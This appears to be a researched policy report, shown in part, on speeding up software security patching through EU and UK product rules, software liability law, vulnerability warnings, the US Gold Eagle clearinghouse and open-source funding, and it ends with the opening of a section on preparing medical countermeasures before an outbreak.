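In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost makers up to €29 billion, about 2 percent of their market's roughly €1.5 trillion turnover. It expected companies to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year because incidents would be fewer and less damaging. Savings of €30 billion a year, a sixth of the lower estimate, would still cover the cost.

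The result depends on an assumption about how many incidents better products would prevent, which could not be measured because no EU-wide law of this kind existed. Better products do little against stolen passwords or employees who fall for fraudulent emails. The expected savings would go to companies, many of which run professional networks where automatic updates need not apply. If those companies keep installing patches slowly, part of the benefit will not appear. The margin is wide enough that the Act could still be worthwhile, but the estimate is a forecast and should not count as evidence that the policy works.

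Many makers may also be unprepared. In *Unaware and Uncertain* (2025), a survey by the Linux Foundation and its security project OpenSSF, 62 percent of respondents were not familiar with the Act or only slightly familiar. A maker in that position is unlikely to have staff ready to send a warning within 24 hours. The share of machines running software from unprepared makers may be far lower than 62 percent, because a few large companies supply much of the software in daily use and have lawyers who follow EU legislation. But the unprepared makers probably include many small firms whose products most need improvement.

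The Act exempts the smallest makers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. They still have to report, and national response teams must offer them a help desk.

### Could attackers steal the reports?

While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an October 2023 open letter that the reports would create a store of information about unpatched flaws. A spy agency that broke into it could learn about flaws before manufacturers had fixed them. Governments that receive the reports might also use them for their own spying.

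The final law limits what the store contains. Makers report only flaws that at least one attacker already uses, and the 72-hour notification covers the general nature of the exploit, not working code. The national team that receives a report can delay forwarding it on good security grounds, for example if the maker expects to release a fix shortly. In rarer cases, a maker can also have the details withheld from ENISA, for example if spreading them would create a serious and immediate danger.

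The platform may also hold few unpatched flaws. Of the vulnerabilities new in 2026, CISA listed about four a week as exploited. If makers reported flaws at that rate and took two weeks to fix each one, the platform would hold eight or nine unpatched flaws at a time. These safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it. Attackers can now turn small clues into exploits within hours, so a general description of an unpatched flaw is more useful to them than it was when the experts wrote their letter. However, the early warnings let national teams protect hospitals and utilities before a patch exists, which a patch deadline cannot do.

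### Does the law burden open-source volunteers?

Early critics feared that volunteers would face the same duties as large companies. The Act avoids this by exempting open-source software that its makers do not earn money from, and people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for. Foundations and other organizations that support a project over time count as "open-source software stewards". They will need a written security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, and some of the reporting duties will apply to them from 11 December 2027. Stewards cannot be fined for violating the Act.

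The Cyber Resilience Act puts the main burden on companies that use open-source code in commercial products. They must check the components they use. If they find a flaw in one, they must report it to the maintainer, fix it in their own product, and share any fix they have written. This could relieve some of the maintainers' backlog. For example, a router company that now patches its own copy without telling the project would have to send the project its patch.

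Maintainers still have to review each patch before accepting it, and companies trying to comply may send them extra questions and reports. The Act doesn't require volunteers to answer or companies to pay for the work. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary programs in which outsiders, including companies that use the software, finance a security assessment of an open-source project. The value of these programs will depend on whether those companies choose to pay.

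### Devices that nobody can update

Some cheap devices cannot receive patches. The Act requires makers of products supplied from December 2027 to ensure that updates can fix vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. A maker that decides that the requirement does not apply must explain why in its documentation and reduce any remaining risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted networks. Authorities can challenge the explanation, but they need enough skilled inspectors to review it.

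The Act does not change devices already in homes and factories. Its reporting duty may reveal that attackers are using them, and their owners can then disconnect or replace them. The Act also encourages, but does not require, makers to consider releasing a product's source code when support ends, so that others can continue the repairs. This would help little with devices that cannot install new software.

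### The lighter British version

Britain's rules for connected consumer products took effect on 29 April 2024, more than three years before the main EU duties apply. They ban universal or easily guessed default passwords, and they require makers to publish a way to report flaws and to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

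The password rule takes effect when a device is sold and, like an automatic update, needs no action from the owner. The support rule only requires makers to state how long they will provide fixes, so a company can comply by stating a short period, whereas the EU will generally require five years. The British approach is cheaper and came into force sooner. It can help buyers who compare support periods, but it will do less for people who buy the cheapest camera and never look at its settings again.

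## Would making software makers liable speed up security fixes?

Liability would probably make new software safer and get patches released sooner, but by itself it gives owners little reason to install those patches. Liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from the software's maker, whereas product rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act let authorities fine a maker that neglects security. People can seldom make such compensation claims today, but EU countries must allow some of them from 9 December 2026.

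### Why makers seldom pay

Suppose a flaw in an accounting program lets criminals lock a furniture company's files. The company loses $200,000 in sales and recovery work, but nobody is hurt and no machine breaks.

The company's license probably rules out a claim against the program's maker. Nearly all software licenses free the maker from liability, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. The software industry says customers can negotiate better terms. Critics reply that few customers have the bargaining power or security knowledge to do so.

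The company could instead sue in tort, which covers harm without relying on a contract. But courts often reject tort claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a review of 123 writings on the subject, points out that cyberattacks cause financial harm more often than physical harm. It cites studies collected by CISA that put the median cost of an incident between $50,000 and $250,000 and the mean between $400,000 and $7 million. A few extremely expensive attacks raise the mean.

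Proving what caused a loss is also difficult. A criminal chose to attack, the breached company may have ignored a patch for months, and the attack may have combined flaws in several products. The software maker can use any of these facts to argue that someone else caused the loss.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

Under negligence, a maker pays if it took less care than a reasonable maker would have. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

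*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the possible loss, and *P* is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. If an extra code review costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by three percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $300,000, which is more than it costs, so a maker that skips it is negligent. Following industry custom is not always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case that DFRLab cites, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of the industry did not supply them.

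Under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Defining a defect is difficult because every large program contains flaws. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford whose proposal Schneier describes in *On Software Liabilities*, found that the question "How buggy is too buggy?" arises in every branch of law he considered.

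A safe harbor protects a maker from lawsuits if it can prove it met a certain standard. Dempsey would base liability on the product itself and the safe harbor on how the maker developed it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of US lawmakers and experts, proposed a safe harbor for companies that patch known vulnerabilities. That would directly reward releasing patches, but Dempsey objected that makers should also be liable for unknown flaws that reasonable coding would have avoided.

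A safe harbor makes a company's duties clearer but gives it no legal reason to exceed the standard. If the standard allows 90 days for a patch, a maker that could finish in 20 gains no extra protection from liability by doing so. Few writers have worked out such details, and only 19 of the 123 works in DFRLab's review discuss requirements for how makers handle or disclose vulnerabilities.

### What EU law will cover

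The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability and treats software, including apps and cloud services, as a product. It applies to products first supplied after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A maker cannot use its license to exclude a claim, and it remains fully liable even if a criminal exploited the flaw.

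Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses.

| Harm caused by a defective product | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An attacker disables a medical device and a patient is injured | Yes |
| A criminal wipes a family's photos and the family pays to recover them | Yes |
| Criminals leak a customer's private data | No, though data protection law may allow a claim |
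| Ransomware stops a company's production | No |

The furniture company would therefore still have no claim. The directive gives makers of consumer devices and of products that can injure people a much stronger reason to improve security than it gives makers of business software. But most of the slow patching Verizon measured was in organizations.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes that defense when the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the maker could have supplied them. Suppose a family buys a storage drive in 2027, researchers reveal a flaw in it in 2028, and the maker never releases a patch. If a criminal then wipes the drive, the family can claim the €900 it paid to recover its photos. According to its explanatory notes,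 the directive does not oblige the maker to provide updates, but the maker must pay for the harm if it doesn't.

If the maker had released a patch and the family had negligently ignored it for six months, a court could reduce or reject the claim. For example, a court that held the family 60 percent responsible might award €360 instead of €900.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Those rules may include the security duties in the Cyber Resilience Act once they apply. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

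A maker can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the maker knew, so a maker gains nothing by failing to look for flaws. The test applies for as long as the maker controls the product, and being able to update it counts as control. As AI models find flaws that people missed for decades, this defense should become harder to use.

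The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into a product it sells is liable for the code's defects.

### How far member states have got

EU governments must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

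Germany published its law on 27 October, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). That brings the total to at least four. German courts will also be able to order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, which could help when a flaw is in a component. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

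If a government misses the deadline, victims in that country generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Britain is considering a similar change. On 8 October its Law Commission proposed treating software as a product under strict liability, and it will take comments until 14 January 2027. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

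### The American debate since 2023

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability to companies that sell insecure products. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* quoted its aim of placing responsibility on "the stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", an idea known as the least cost avoider. The proposal would not have made end users liable, nor the open-source developers whose components companies use. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law.

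In late 2024 the White House was still gathering opinions on software liability. Legal experts had urged it to let victims sue in tort, but officials were considering regulation, at least to define how much care software makers must take. They expected to finish consulting by the end of March 2025, two months after the administration's term ended.

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the patchwork of federal and state rules that American companies still faced in June 2026. Much of it applies to organizations that hold data, not to those that write software. For example, Californians can claim $100 to $750 each if a business fails to maintain reasonable security and exposes their unencrypted personal information. A breach affecting 100,000 people could therefore cost $10 million to $75 million. Unlike liability for software makers, the risk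 of such claims gives the owner of a vulnerable system a direct reason to install patches.

AI may make these duties stricter. Simon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to argue that a company should have used the AI defenses available to it. A court applying Hand's formula might agree. If AI lowered the cost of the code review from $200,000 to $20,000, skipping the review would be negligent whenever the review could have prevented more than $20,000 in expected losses.

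The many flaws found by AI have also prompted new proposals, though not all of them involve liability. ISACA's *Software Liability at a Tipping Point*, an opinion article, argues that software vendors should be liable for defects much as carmakers are. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, blames the flaws on an industry that put rapid release ahead of secure design. But she calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair, in an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. The executive order of 2 June took a similar approach by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patch distribution.

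### Who should bear the cost?

Compensation can weaken a user's reason to install patches. Suppose installing a patch costs a user $100 in time and disruption, and skipping it carries an expected loss of $150.

| Rule | Cost of patching | Expected loss without the patch | Does the user patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 | $150 | Yes |
| Maker refunds 60% of any loss | $100 | $60 | No |
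| Maker refunds 60%, except when the user ignored a patch | $100 | $150 | Yes |
| Maker pays half the cost of patching | $50 | $150 | Yes |

Reducing the compensation that users who ignore patches can claim only restores the incentive to patch that they had before liability. A user with an expected loss of $80 would not patch under any of the first three rules, and would do so only if the cost of patching were shared.

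Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modeled users' patching decisions in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). In their model, each user decides whether to patch, and unpatched users put others at risk. When security risk and patching costs are both high, paying users of commercial software a rebate for patching is better for both society and the maker's profits than forcing everyone to patch, taxing use or leaving users to decide alone.

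In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), August and Tunca compared making software makers liable for users' losses, making them liable for users' patching costs, and setting government security standards. In the short run, when makers cannot yet improve their software, liability for losses does not benefit society. Over a longer period, it can increase investment in security and benefit society, but only if zero-day attacks, which occur before a patch exists, are rare enough. In that case, government standards can do even better. If zero-day attacks are common and patching is not too expensive, the best policy is to require makers to pay part of the patching costs.

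Attacks on critical flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog typically begin before disclosure, according to Qualys. For flaws like these, under the model, helping users pay for patching is a better policy than compensating their losses. However, attackers exploit only a small share of all flaws, so it is unclear which case best describes the software market as a whole.

### How do makers respond to pressure?

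No country has held software makers broadly liable for long enough to show the effect on patching. The closest evidence on patch release is about the public disclosure of flaws, which is a different kind of pressure on vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public vulnerability database, to compare how likely vendors were to release a patch before and after disclosure.

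Disclosure made vendors nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a constant 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would have an even chance of releasing it within 69 days. At 2.5 percent a day, that would fall to about 27 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

The study shows that vendors can often patch faster when they have more to lose by delaying, but it does not show how they would respond to lawsuits. The flaws were also not disclosed at random. People may have published some of them because they expected a patch soon, which would make disclosure appear to speed up patching more than it does.

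Breach notification laws are the closest comparison for harm to the public. Using US state data from 2002 to 2009, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that adopting these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Like liability, the laws made security failures more costly, but they applied to companies that held data rather than to software makers. Some of the reduction may also have come from customers who froze their accounts after a warning.

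Both studies suggest that liability would have some effect, but neither measures how quickly owners install patches. Better evidence will take years. The European Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by 9 December 2030.

### From a liable maker to a patched machine

Liability could help most before a product goes on sale, because a flaw that the maker never introduces needs no patch. Safer code therefore protects even owners who don't install updates. If liability prevented a fifth of the dangerous flaws in new products, it would cut exposure to such flaws by about a fifth on all machines running those products, but software already in use would not benefit.

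Liability also gives makers a reason to release patches sooner, but the possible gain is limited. In the CSET model, eliminating the patch-writing delay lowers exposure on day 100 by 17 percent. Writing patches 2.5 times as fast would lower it by less.

Whether the patch gets installed then depends on who controls installation. A maker that fears claims may turn on automatic updates. If owners have to install the patch by hand, the maker satisfies the directive's rule on missing updates once the patch is available. An owner who ignores the patch may lose part of a future claim, but this is a weak incentive for people who have never heard of the law and no incentive for companies, which cannot claim under the directive.

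Insurers can give companies a stronger reason to patch by putting conditions on coverage. A cyber insurance policy pays for some of a company's losses after an attack, so without conditions it may weaken the incentive to patch, as the 60 percent refund does in the table above. The insurer Chubb has a "neglected software" clause, under which the policyholder keeps full coverage for 45 days after a flaw appears in the public catalog, and then bears a growing share of any loss if it has not installed the patch. If such a clause left a company to pay 25 percent of a $400,000 loss after 90 days, ignoring the patch could cost it $100,000.

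Such clauses affect only insured organizations, and a company may not learn that its coverage has shrunk until it makes a claim. Pressure to patch quickly can also increase an insurer's losses. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* warns that one faulty AI-generated patch could damage thousands of companies at once, and an insurer might have to pay many of their claims.

### Cost, innovation and small developers

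The software trade group BSA argues that liability would distract companies from improving security. Its policy director, Henry Young, told The Record that time spent thinking about liability leaves less time for "higher-value activities". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, replied that lawsuits have not destroyed the car industry. Her example shows that an industry can survive liability, but not that software liability would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. A badly drafted law could lead companies to spend more on paperwork than on code.

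Opponents also say the market already punishes insecure products. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, disputed this by pointing to makers of VPNs, programs meant to protect internet connections. Opponents have a stronger argument that many attacks use phishing rather than software flaws, which limits what liability can achieve even if it works well for the remaining attacks.

Liability could also lead makers to withhold a patch if courts treat it as an admission of guilt, or to rush one out to avoid a claim. The EU directive guards against the first risk by stating that a better version or an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. It also holds makers liable for harmful updates, which gives them a reason to test patches before release.

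The argument that liability hurts innovation has divided the European Parliament, where lawmakers disagree about reviving separate liability rules for AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member's reply: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But some useful products may never reach the market if their makers fear large claims, which is why some countries shield vaccine makers from lawsuits. Michael Price of VulnCheck, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, wants more regulation in the United States but warns against going so far that it kills innovation.

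Small developers face the most risk, because one large claim could bankrupt them. The directive lets a small software firm and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from the firm. An injured person can still sue the small firm, and governments are not allowed to cap the amount. A two-person company that sells an app directly to consumers has no manufacturer to make such an agreement with, so it may need to buy insurance.

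## What helps organizations that no mandate reaches?

A small clinic, a town water system or a ten-person firm seldom faces a binding patch deadline, and volunteer maintainers are largely exempt from product rules and liability. Many of them would fix a serious flaw if they knew about it and had someone to do the work. Governments and researchers have mostly tried to help by sending warnings. Mass emails have achieved little, but warnings have done better when they reached the right person and ignoring them had consequences. There is much less evidence on what money or free labor would achieve.

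### Why most emailed warnings fail

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) tested warnings on more than 44,000 websites with security flaws. The researchers split the sites into five equal groups and emailed a different type of contact for each of four groups: general addresses such as info@ or security@, the person who registered the domain, the company hosting the site, or a third party such as a national response team. The fifth group received no warning. The researchers sent reminders every two weeks and kept checking whether the flaws could still be exploited.

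Of 35,832 reports, only 2,064 (5.8 percent) reached someone who could use them. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40 percent. After a month, 74.5 percent of the sites were still exploitable.

Some owners would have repaired their sites anyway. Stock and colleagues' *Errata Slip* reports a corrected fix rate 7.7 percent higher than in the unwarned group when the warning went to a general address, and 13.8 percent higher when it went to the registered owner. These are probably relative increases, in which case about 23 of every 100 sites would have been repaired without a warning, and the warnings added two or three more. The number of readers gives a similar estimate, since 40 percent of 2,064 is about 830 repairs, or 2.3 per 100 warnings.

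Delivering the warnings was a larger problem than difficult repairs, which explain little of this result. Three of the flaws were in WordPress, a program for building websites, and its current version already fixed them, so those owners only had to update. The researchers had ruled out delivering warnings by phone or contact form because nobody could make tens of thousands of calls. *Make notifications great again*, a study of warnings about misconfigured internet name servers, lists other ways a message can fail. The sender may not identify the right recipient, or the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the warning.

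The content of the message matters too. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) warned thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. They left control groups unwarned, and varied who received the warning and how much it explained. The best approach was to write directly to the network's registered contact and put the details in the message itself. Stock and colleagues had instead asked recipients to fetch the technical report from a website or an automated mail service, which someone wary of fraud might reasonably refuse to do. Even with the best approach, most recipients took no action, and repeating the warning did not help.

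### What a consequence adds

Two later studies tested stronger measures. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) scanned 1.3 million websites and found that 12.7 percent had a data protection mistake that could make the owner legally liable. Its randomized experiment on 4,754 sites varied the warning's sender, its wording and whether it came by email or letter.

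In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 1,688 home customers of an internet provider. Attackers could use these customers' equipment to flood other people's networks with traffic. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their connection until they dealt with the problem, emailed others, and left a third group alone. Quarantined customers could lift the restriction themselves, so the penalty was mild.

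| Study | Fixed without contact | Fixed after an email | Fixed after the strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues | About 23% (estimate) | About 26% (estimate) | Not tested |
| Maass and colleagues | 9.2% | 33.9% (privacy warning from computer scientists) | 76.3% (letter about legal compliance from a legal research group) |
| Çetin and colleagues | Over half | 76% | 87% (quarantine) |

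The legal letter differed from the computer scientists' email in three ways, so the whole gap of 42 percentage points cannot be attributed to the threat of liability. For example, a paper letter may be harder to overlook. The rate was high among the provider's uncontacted customers because many of the vulnerable devices were online only briefly. Quarantine added 11 percentage points to the rate achieved with email, and the provider's emails did well partly because it knew who its customers were.

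Quarantine suits home customers better than essential services, since cutting off a hospital's connection could harm patients. A legal warning is safer, but it works only if the recipient could be held liable, and many owners of vulnerable machines could not be.

### Warnings from governments

Under its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which began in January 2023, CISA looks for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs use. Regional employees then call or email the owner, identify the device and explain how to protect it. If CISA cannot tell who owns a device, it can subpoena the internet provider for the name. CISA reported that it sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and that in 852 cases (49 percent) the owner patched the device, protected it another way or took it offline.

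The 49 percent repair rate after CISA's warnings is far better than the response to Stock's emails, but CISA had no unwarned group for comparison. Over half of the internet provider's uncontacted customers also stopped being vulnerable, so CISA's rate does not by itself show that the warnings worked. The agency could test this by delaying a random share of its less urgent warnings by a week or two and comparing the repair rates.

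The British government's evidence has a similar weakness. Its Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans public bodies' systems and tells the bodies what to repair. In early 2026 the government reported that the typical time to fix serious flaws in their internet domain settings had fallen from nearly two months to a little over a week. This is a large improvement, but other changes over the same period may have contributed to it. A government can also press public bodies to respond in ways it cannot press a private clinic.

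Personal contact is hard to expand. CISA's 1,754 warnings amount to about 34 a week, and the agency now has fewer staff than it did then. Automation has not yet removed the need for people, since *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still lists finding reliable contacts at scale as one of the main challenges for researchers who send warnings.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

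The US government's newest program of this kind handles the large number of flaws that AI models find. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws, check them and pass them on. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. According to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the order also prohibits mandatory licensing of AI models, and companies choose whether to take part in the clearinghouse and whether to give the government early access to new models.

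The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates vulnerability repairs, with open-source organizations and infrastructure companies. The government did not name the companies at the launch, but Anthropic said it would take part, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The clearinghouse cannot order a company to make repairs, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted.

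Gold Eagle's software first screens incoming reports for false alarms and duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A report that meets CISA's disclosure standards then opens a case in VINCE, a platform run at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC analysts coordinate with the maker of the affected software. Validated information is supposed to go to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The agencies have said little about how they decide which flaws to handle first, though CISA's own patching directive offers one possible method.

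Gold Eagle's results are also unknown. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank flaws, but it gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

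Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that checks findings before they reach maintainers, removes duplicates and sends each fix to everyone affected. It would give overloaded volunteers free labor. But she says CERT/CC lacks enough funded analysts for a program this size, and without them reports could wait weeks or months for review. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, says most finders will also keep writing to vendors and maintainers first, and the clearinghouse can't remove duplicates from reports it doesn't receive.

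Lorenc expects more from the later steps. He wants the government to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so they could tell a water utility which of its hundred open flaws to repair first, or how to shield a pump controller it cannot patch. The notification experiments support giving specific instructions, but they also suggest that many utilities would not act on an email. Having staff who can phone the utility, and perhaps help with the repair, would matter more than how well the flaws are ranked. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf expresses a similar view in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, saying the program must support and fund defenders, not just tell them what to fix.

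Some critics would prefer no federal clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, says private companies already do this work well, and that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each started their own coordination project. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also prefers decentralized disclosure and warns that a state-run hub invites groupthink and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract spies, and would be more valuable to them than the EU's reporting platform, which collects only flaws already under attack.

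Decentralized disclosure works well for companies with a security team to receive the reports, but it does less for a town utility that belongs to no industry coalition and would not know which of several hubs to follow. Stamos's alternative, a better-staffed CISA, would address that problem more directly than a new database or additional private ones.

Companies also hesitate to share what they know about threats because it could be used against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those that do. Its long-term authority ended in September 2025, and a Senate dispute has blocked a lasting renewal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Why Trusted Data-Sharing Is Top of Mind for FedCiv Leaders* (2026). The latest short extension expires in December 2026. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the president's AI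 task force discussed on 12 November how infrastructure operators could report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

### Paying for discovery or paying for repair

Most of the new support for open-source software helps people find flaws. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, valued at its own prices, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Maintainers can use the credits to search for flaws and to draft and test patches, but not to pay someone to decide whether a patch is right.

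As a rough estimate, a patch might cost $8,000, assuming that it takes two weeks of full-time work and that a skilled developer costs $4,000 a week, an invented but plausible wage. At that price, $4 million would pay for 500 patches. By November, Anthropic had reported almost 4,500 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Patching them all would cost about $36 million. The true cost is probably lower, because some of those reports are duplicates or minor bugs and a patch that takes two weeks to appear seldom takes two weeks of full-time work. Even $36 million is only about a third of the value of the credits.

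Funding would not produce patches immediately, because a volunteer with another job may be unable to work more hours at any price, and a newcomer needs time to learn the code. Funders could still pay for tasks that do not require years of experience with a project, such as reproducing reports, discarding duplicates and writing tests. At aiohttp, a security firm checked the reports first and the repairs were quick, which suggests that this kind of help is useful, though this is only one project.

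Bug bounties have a similar imbalance, because they pay people to find bugs but leave the repair to the project. Many companies are now pausing these programs because AI finds more bugs than their teams can check, according to *Is Patching Dead?*, a SecurityWeek opinion article by a security marketing executive. A bounty could instead pay when a maintainer accepts a finished patch. Maintainers would then receive proposed fixes instead of bare reports, but without paid reviewers they might still have a backlog, this time of AI-written patches.

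CSIS calls for money from Congress and for a coalition of companies that would give open-source projects, small firms and local utilities free tools, funds and technical experts. The experts may be the most valuable part for a utility without security staff, because a free scanner would find more problems but the utility would have nobody to fix them.

### Replacing or shielding old systems

Workers cannot patch equipment whose maker has stopped supporting it. CSIS says its proposed coalition should help secure the aging control systems of water and electric utilities, among other things. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that Michael Duffy, the federal government's acting chief information security officer, said in October 2026 that a council of agency security chiefs was working to speed up the replacement of outdated edge devices, which connect an agency's network to the internet. That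 effort does not extend to cities or hospitals, which must pay for new devices from their own budgets.

Where replacement has to wait, owners can still reduce the danger from unpatched flaws. In Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*, Doug Britton of RunSafe Security argues that defenders should complement patching by making whole classes of flaws harder to exploit, since repairs can be weeks or months away. He points to memory errors, which made up about 70 percent of the flaws that Microsoft cataloged each year. His company has a commercial interest in this approach, but the argument fits organizations with few staff, because one protective change can cover flaws that nobody has found yet. Someone still has to install that protection, and on a pump controller or a hospital monitor this takes the same testing and downtime that delay an ordinary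 patch.

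## Can medical countermeasures be cleared and stocked before an outbreak?

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices used against an outbreak or a biological attack. Much of the work on a vaccine or drug can happen before anyone falls ill. Regulators can review safety data and agree on how to run a trial, and governments can buy doses and decide who pays for any injuries they cause. This preparation can save more time than designing the vaccine or drug faster, because even the quickest Covid-19 vaccines spent most of 2020 in trials. It works best against threats that someone foresaw, and it protects people only if they take the product.

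### Where the time went in 2020

The genome of the Covid-19 virus became public on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine, according to its slides (Moderna, 2020). The vaccine's messenger RNA (mRNA) instructs the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognize it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome's release.

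Most of the dates below come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccines. The date of the first shipment comes from Moderna's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*, the date of the first efficacy result from BioCentury's *Moderna COVID-19 vaccine validates mRNA platform, suggests success of other vaccines* (2020), and the date of the application from a later Moderna release (2020).

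| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and testing the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Early trials, up to the start of Phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the first efficacy result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Final analysis and application | 16–30 November | 14 |
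| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Designing the COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The trials took 245 days from the first volunteer to the first efficacy result, or 72 percent of the total time. Design was quick because earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown researchers which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape. Faster design would help more with a virus that has no well-studied relatives, or one that ordinary vaccines don't work against, such as HIV, which still has no licensed vaccine after four decades of research.

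Much of the trial time was spent waiting. Before Phase 3 could start, the company needed immune results from Phase 1 volunteers who had received both doses, a safety report from Phase 2 and animal data, according to a presentation by Moderna (2020). Phase 3 then gave the vaccine to half of 30,000 volunteers and a placebo to the other half. With groups of equal size, the result is easy to calculate:

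Efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccinated group ÷ cases in the placebo group)

The final analysis counted 11 cases among the vaccinated and 185 in the placebo group, which gives 94.1 percent.

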